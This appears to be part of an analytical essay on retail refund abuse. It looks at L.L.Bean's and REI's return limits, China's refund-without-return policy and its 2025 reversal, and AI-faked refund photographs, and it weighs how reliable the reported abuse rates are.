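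### L.L.Bean's guarantee

The Maine outdoor retailer L.L.Bean was known for a satisfaction guarantee with no time limit. According to the Portland Press Herald, a customer could return almost any product, whatever its age or condition, and get a new one, the nearest equivalent or a gift card for its last known price. On 9 February 2018 the company limited returns to one year and began to require proof of purchase, although it still replaces products with manufacturing defects after a year. The company said in a statement quoted by the Bangor Daily News (2018) that the limit did not apply to earlier purchases.

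L.L. Bean's chief executive, Stephen Smith, told the Press Herald that about 15% of recent returns abused the guarantee, double the share of a few years earlier. The Associated Press article *LL Bean dropping its unlimited returns policy* reports that the company had lost $250 million in five years on returned items fit only for landfill. Some of that loss must have come from faulty items rather than abuse.

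Whether 15% was above the break-even share depends on what the guarantee was worth. If an abusive return cost $50, unlimited returns would have broken even if each honest return brought in about $9 more than it would have under a one-year limit. The company published neither figure. It surveyed about 7,000 customers on the change, and 87% were neutral or in favour, which suggests that honest customers placed little value on being able to return items after the first year.

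Many of the people counted in the 15% were not exploiters in the sense used here. A clerk who took back slippers that had fallen apart could see their condition, and the rule required her to refund them. The Penny Hoarder's *How Dishonesty Ruined L.L. Bean’s Once-Amazing Return Policy* quotes a fashion blogger who got about $100 for a 15-year-old jacket after staff at one of the stores had told her to return it. A parent who calls a jacket unsatisfactory because the child has outgrown it is hiding the real reason for the return, but the company's figure covers both kinds of return. An operator who tells an agent to refund everything will have the same trouble working out who has abused the policy.

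The executives blamed the growth on customers who shared their return stories on social media, and on their own advertising of the guarantee. That is plausible, but they gave no evidence to distinguish it from a simpler explanation. An unlimited guarantee covers everything the company has ever sold, so the stock of old boots in attics and thrift shops grows every year, and returns can grow with it even if customers learn nothing from each other. Some people did make a business of buying used goods at yard sales and returning them. Shawn Gorman, the chairman, said a shirt he had given to charity, with his name in it, was returned to one of the stores.

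Cost-cutting also played some part. At the same time, the company introduced a $50 minimum for free shipping, offered early retirement and changed its pensions. It had floated the new return policy a year earlier. According to The Penny Hoarder, it was looking for savings, while Multichannel Merchant's *L.L. Bean Makes Changes to Longstanding Returns Policy* gave abuse as the reason. Both are probably right, since a company short of money looks first for losses it can justify stopping. The limit may have had little effect, though. According to Fortune (2018), L.L.Bean said it would affect only a small percentage of returns. One customer told the Press Herald about a couple who had returned a canoe and camping gear after a two-week holiday, which the new terms still allow.

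Customers filed four lawsuits over L.L. Bean's change to its return policy. A lawyer in the California case argued that people had paid a premium for the guarantee, according to Maine Public (2018). The judge dismissed the case because the plaintiff was complaining only about a hypothetical future refusal, according to Bangor Daily News (2019). By then judges had dismissed three of the four lawsuits, according to LegalReader's *Lawsuit Against L.L. Bean’s Return Policy Just Got Dismissed* (2019). So a firm can apparently withdraw generous terms for future sales without much legal risk, but it is much harder to withdraw a promise that a bot has already made to a customer.

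### Barring a few customers

REI, another American outdoor retailer, had a similar reputation, and people jokingly called it "Rental Equipment Inc." It limited returns to one year in about 2013, but abuse continued within the limit. In 2024, after warnings and probation had failed, REI barred some of its members from making returns or exchanges, although they could still shop there. The ban covered fewer than 0.02% of its 24 million members, which Axios (2024) calculates is roughly 4,800 people. According to Retail Dive, these members returned 79% of what they bought. On average they had sent back $2,400 of goods in a year, $1,400 of it used.

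Gear Patrol's *REI Changes Its Legendary Return Policy, with Crackdowns on the Way* notes that REI had lost over $300 million the year before. Cutting costs may have been one motive for the change, but the sums are too small for it to be the only one. Used returns worth $1,400 each from 4,800 people come to $6.7 million, about 2% of the loss. Good Morning America reported REI's own explanation, that it wanted to preserve the benefit for as many members as possible. That fits the numbers fairly well, since the other 99.98% of members kept their one-year return window.

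L.L.Bean could hardly have done the same. Smith complained of "huge numbers of customers who come in with no buying history at all", and a shop can't bar people it doesn't recognise. REI has a record of each member, and anyone who wanted a fresh start would at least have to buy another $30 membership. Generous players in the repeated games also need to recognise the other players. REI has not published what happened to abusive returns after the ban, so it is unclear whether the ban worked or members' relatives made the returns instead.

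### Refund without return in China

Pinduoduo, a Chinese budget shopping platform, introduced refunds without return in 2021. *How 'Refund Only' Policies and Shipping Insurance Are Undermining Merchants* (Bao, 2024) reports that a customer with a complaint could ask for the money back within 15 days of receiving an order and keep the goods. Pinduoduo decided whether to grant the refund, but the merchant bore the loss. The stated aim was to force merchants to improve their quality. Merchants told Nikkei Asia, in an article republished by KrASIA, that Pinduoduo monitored their chats with buyers and refunded the buyer at once if it thought the seller was not responding politely.

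Generous refund terms won customers for Pinduoduo, while merchants bore almost all of L, the loss per exploiter. Because L was close to zero for the platform, its break-even share of exploiters was close to 100%, so it could stay generous however many buyers lied, at least until merchants left or someone intervened.

Its rivals copied the policy because Pinduoduo was taking their buyers. Taobao and JD.com adopted it in the last week of December 2023, according to Sixth Tone (2023), and by early 2024 it was standard across the industry. Caixin's *E-Commerce Platforms’ Buyer-Friendly Policies Leave Door Open for Scammers* (2024) reports that revenue at Pinduoduo's parent company grew 44% in the third quarter of 2024, compared with about 5% for JD.com and Alibaba, Taobao's owner. The parent company also owns the overseas shopping app Temu, so the growth can't all be credited to the refund policy.

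Customers learned to abuse the policy from one another, and some paid for lessons. Huanqiu found groups that charged newcomers between 28.8 and 298 yuan (about $4 to $40) to learn how to complain and what to tell customer service. In theory, exploiters have a reason to keep a good technique to themselves, but fees give them a reason to teach it, since one pupil at the top price earns them as much as 30 refunds on a 9.9-yuan fan. Other people could benefit without lessons. On Alibaba's second-hand site, agents offered to buy goods for strangers at 20% to 30% below the listed price, then claimed the refund themselves and left the merchant with the loss. Bao writes that the abuse was replicating "like a virus", which is a journalist's description and not a measured rate.

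Merchants are clearly angry, but their losses are harder to establish. The seller of that fan, which normally cost 29.9 yuan, told Bao that of 200 orders in a promotion, more than 20 ended in a refund without return and another 80 in an ordinary return. A more useful comparison comes from a woman who sold identical boxes of make-up samples on Pinduoduo and Taobao. She told Nikkei that she got more requests for refunds without return on Pinduoduo, where they came to about 5% of her sales. Since the goods were the same, the difference must come from the platforms' rules or their customers.

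Few disputes reached court. *2024年电商平台“仅退款”调查报告* (2024), a report by the Chinese e-commerce research firm 网经社, counts only about 500 cases between 2021 and July 2024. Merchants won more of the published cases than they lost, but losing could cost far more than the refund. One merchant who sued over 50 yuan for fizzy drinks lost and had to bear about 2,600 yuan in costs.

### Why the platforms gave it up

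In August 2024 Taobao began letting merchants with high ratings negotiate with buyers before the platform stepped in, and used a model to identify buyers who made claims suspiciously often. A few months later it said it was blocking more than 400,000 unreasonable refunds a day and had paid merchants over 300 million yuan in compensation after successful appeals. These are Taobao's own figures, and the share of requests that were abusive can't be calculated without the total.

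The general retreat from generous refunds came on 22 April 2025, when Taobao, JD.com, Pinduoduo, Douyin and Kuaishou all proposed changes to their rules, according to Caixin's *E-Commerce Giants' Refund U-Turn* (2025). *China's e-commerce giants revise consumer refund rules* (Fan, 2025) reports that merchants would handle refund requests under the changes. Generous refunds would still be possible, but the merchants who pay for them would decide.

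Regulation best explains why five competitors changed their policies on the same Tuesday. Bloomberg Law's *Chinese E-Commerce Platforms to End Refund-Without-Returns* (2025) relays a Reuters report that officials had told platforms to end the practice by July, partly to ease financial pressure. Merchant protest had achieved little. In March 2023 sellers flooded shops on Pinduoduo with malicious orders, yet nine months later its rivals adopted the same refund policy. Saturation probably mattered too, since a perk that every platform offers no longer wins customers from the others. But the platforms were in something like a prisoner's dilemma, because any platform that dropped the perk alone risked losing buyers. An Alibaba insider told Caixin that rivalry had also prevented a joint response to fraud.

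Abuse therefore ended the policy after about four years, but more through complaints to the authorities than through its effect on the platforms' finances. Fullpath acted faster, shutting down its car dealer's chatbot in a day, mostly because its own client had the problem.

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *网络交易平台规则监督管理办法* (2025), in force since February 2026, forbids platforms to force merchants to give refunds without getting the goods back. A platform that lightens one side's burden of proof must also look for people who abuse this. If software alone penalises a buyer or merchant, that person can demand a human review, so an operator that bars suspicious customers automatically needs staff to hear their appeals.

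*Should A Platform Adopt the Refund-Only Policy?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), however, presents a model in which a refund-only policy can make pricing more efficient and leave nobody worse off, depending on the type of product and the cost of shipping. This fits the policy's origin in perishable goods, which are hardly worth sending back.

### Faked photographs

Shops that stop trusting customers' refund claims usually ask for a photograph, but image generators have made photographs easy to fake. Lu reports that Chinese sellers received AI-altered pictures of mouldy fruit and a rusty electric toothbrush around the Double 11 shopping festival in November 2025. China Daily (2025) describes a buyer who sent a seller AI-made evidence that her crabs had arrived dead. The seller paid 195 yuan, then noticed that the numbers of male and female crabs differed between the photos and the videos.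 The police detained the buyer for eight days.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, includes this kind of fraud in its register of AI incidents. *AI-Generated Fake Images Used in E-Commerce Refund Fraud in China* (2026), an entry in the register, mentions a surge in such claims and new detection tools that the authorities have launched. The entry is an AI-generated summary and gives no count, so the surge could partly be an increase in reporting.

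If fakes become common, the case for asking for photographs gets weaker. If the lamp shop's proof requirement catches only one false claim in five, generosity costs £10 more per exploiter than strictness, instead of £50, and the break-even share of exploiters rises from 3.8% to 17%. The shop would lose money to liars under either policy, but the strict one would also annoy honest customers.

### What share of customers abuse refunds

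Firms seldom publish this, and the figures they do publish count different things.

| Who gave the figure | Figure | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| L.L.Bean, 2018 | About 15%, double a few years earlier | Recent returns |
| REI, 2024 | Under 0.02% | Members barred from returns |
| REI, in a reply to a complaint | Under 1% | Members who abuse the policy |
| 网经社, 2024 | 25% | Surveyed consumers who would use refund without return to get free goods |

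In its reply on the website of the Better Business Bureau, an American complaints body, REI gave only an upper limit of 1%. That would be 280,000 of its 28 million members, far more than it barred.

The Chinese survey deserves the least trust. 网经社 runs a complaints channel for merchants and doesn't explain how it chose its respondents. It reports surveying nearly 1,000 consumers, but every exact percentage it gives for them fits a sample of 336. Over 70% of these consumers had never or rarely used refund without return, so the 25% may reflect attitudes more than behavior. If the percentages in its survey of over 2,000 merchants refer to orders, they imply that about a quarter of the typical seller's orders ended in such a refund. Few low-margin shops would survive that rate, and merchants with a grievance had the most reason to respond.

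Industry totals don't help much either, because a sum in dollars doesn't show how many customers cheat. KIRO 7's *REI bans frequent returners as return fraud costs retailers billions annually* cites a figure of over $100 billion for return fraud in 2023 from the National Retail Federation, the American retailers' trade body. The federation's members benefit if the public believes stricter terms are necessary, and companies that sell fraud-prevention software benefit even more clearly from large figures.

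L.L.Bean's 15% and REI's fraction of 1% could describe much the same behaviour. Suppose ten of a shop's 1,000 customers abuse the terms and return eight items each in a year, while the other 990 return 450 items between them. The abusers are 1% of customers but make 15% of the returns. If the shop limited each customer to two returns a year, the abusers could make only 20, or about 4% of the total, and most honest customers would be unaffected.
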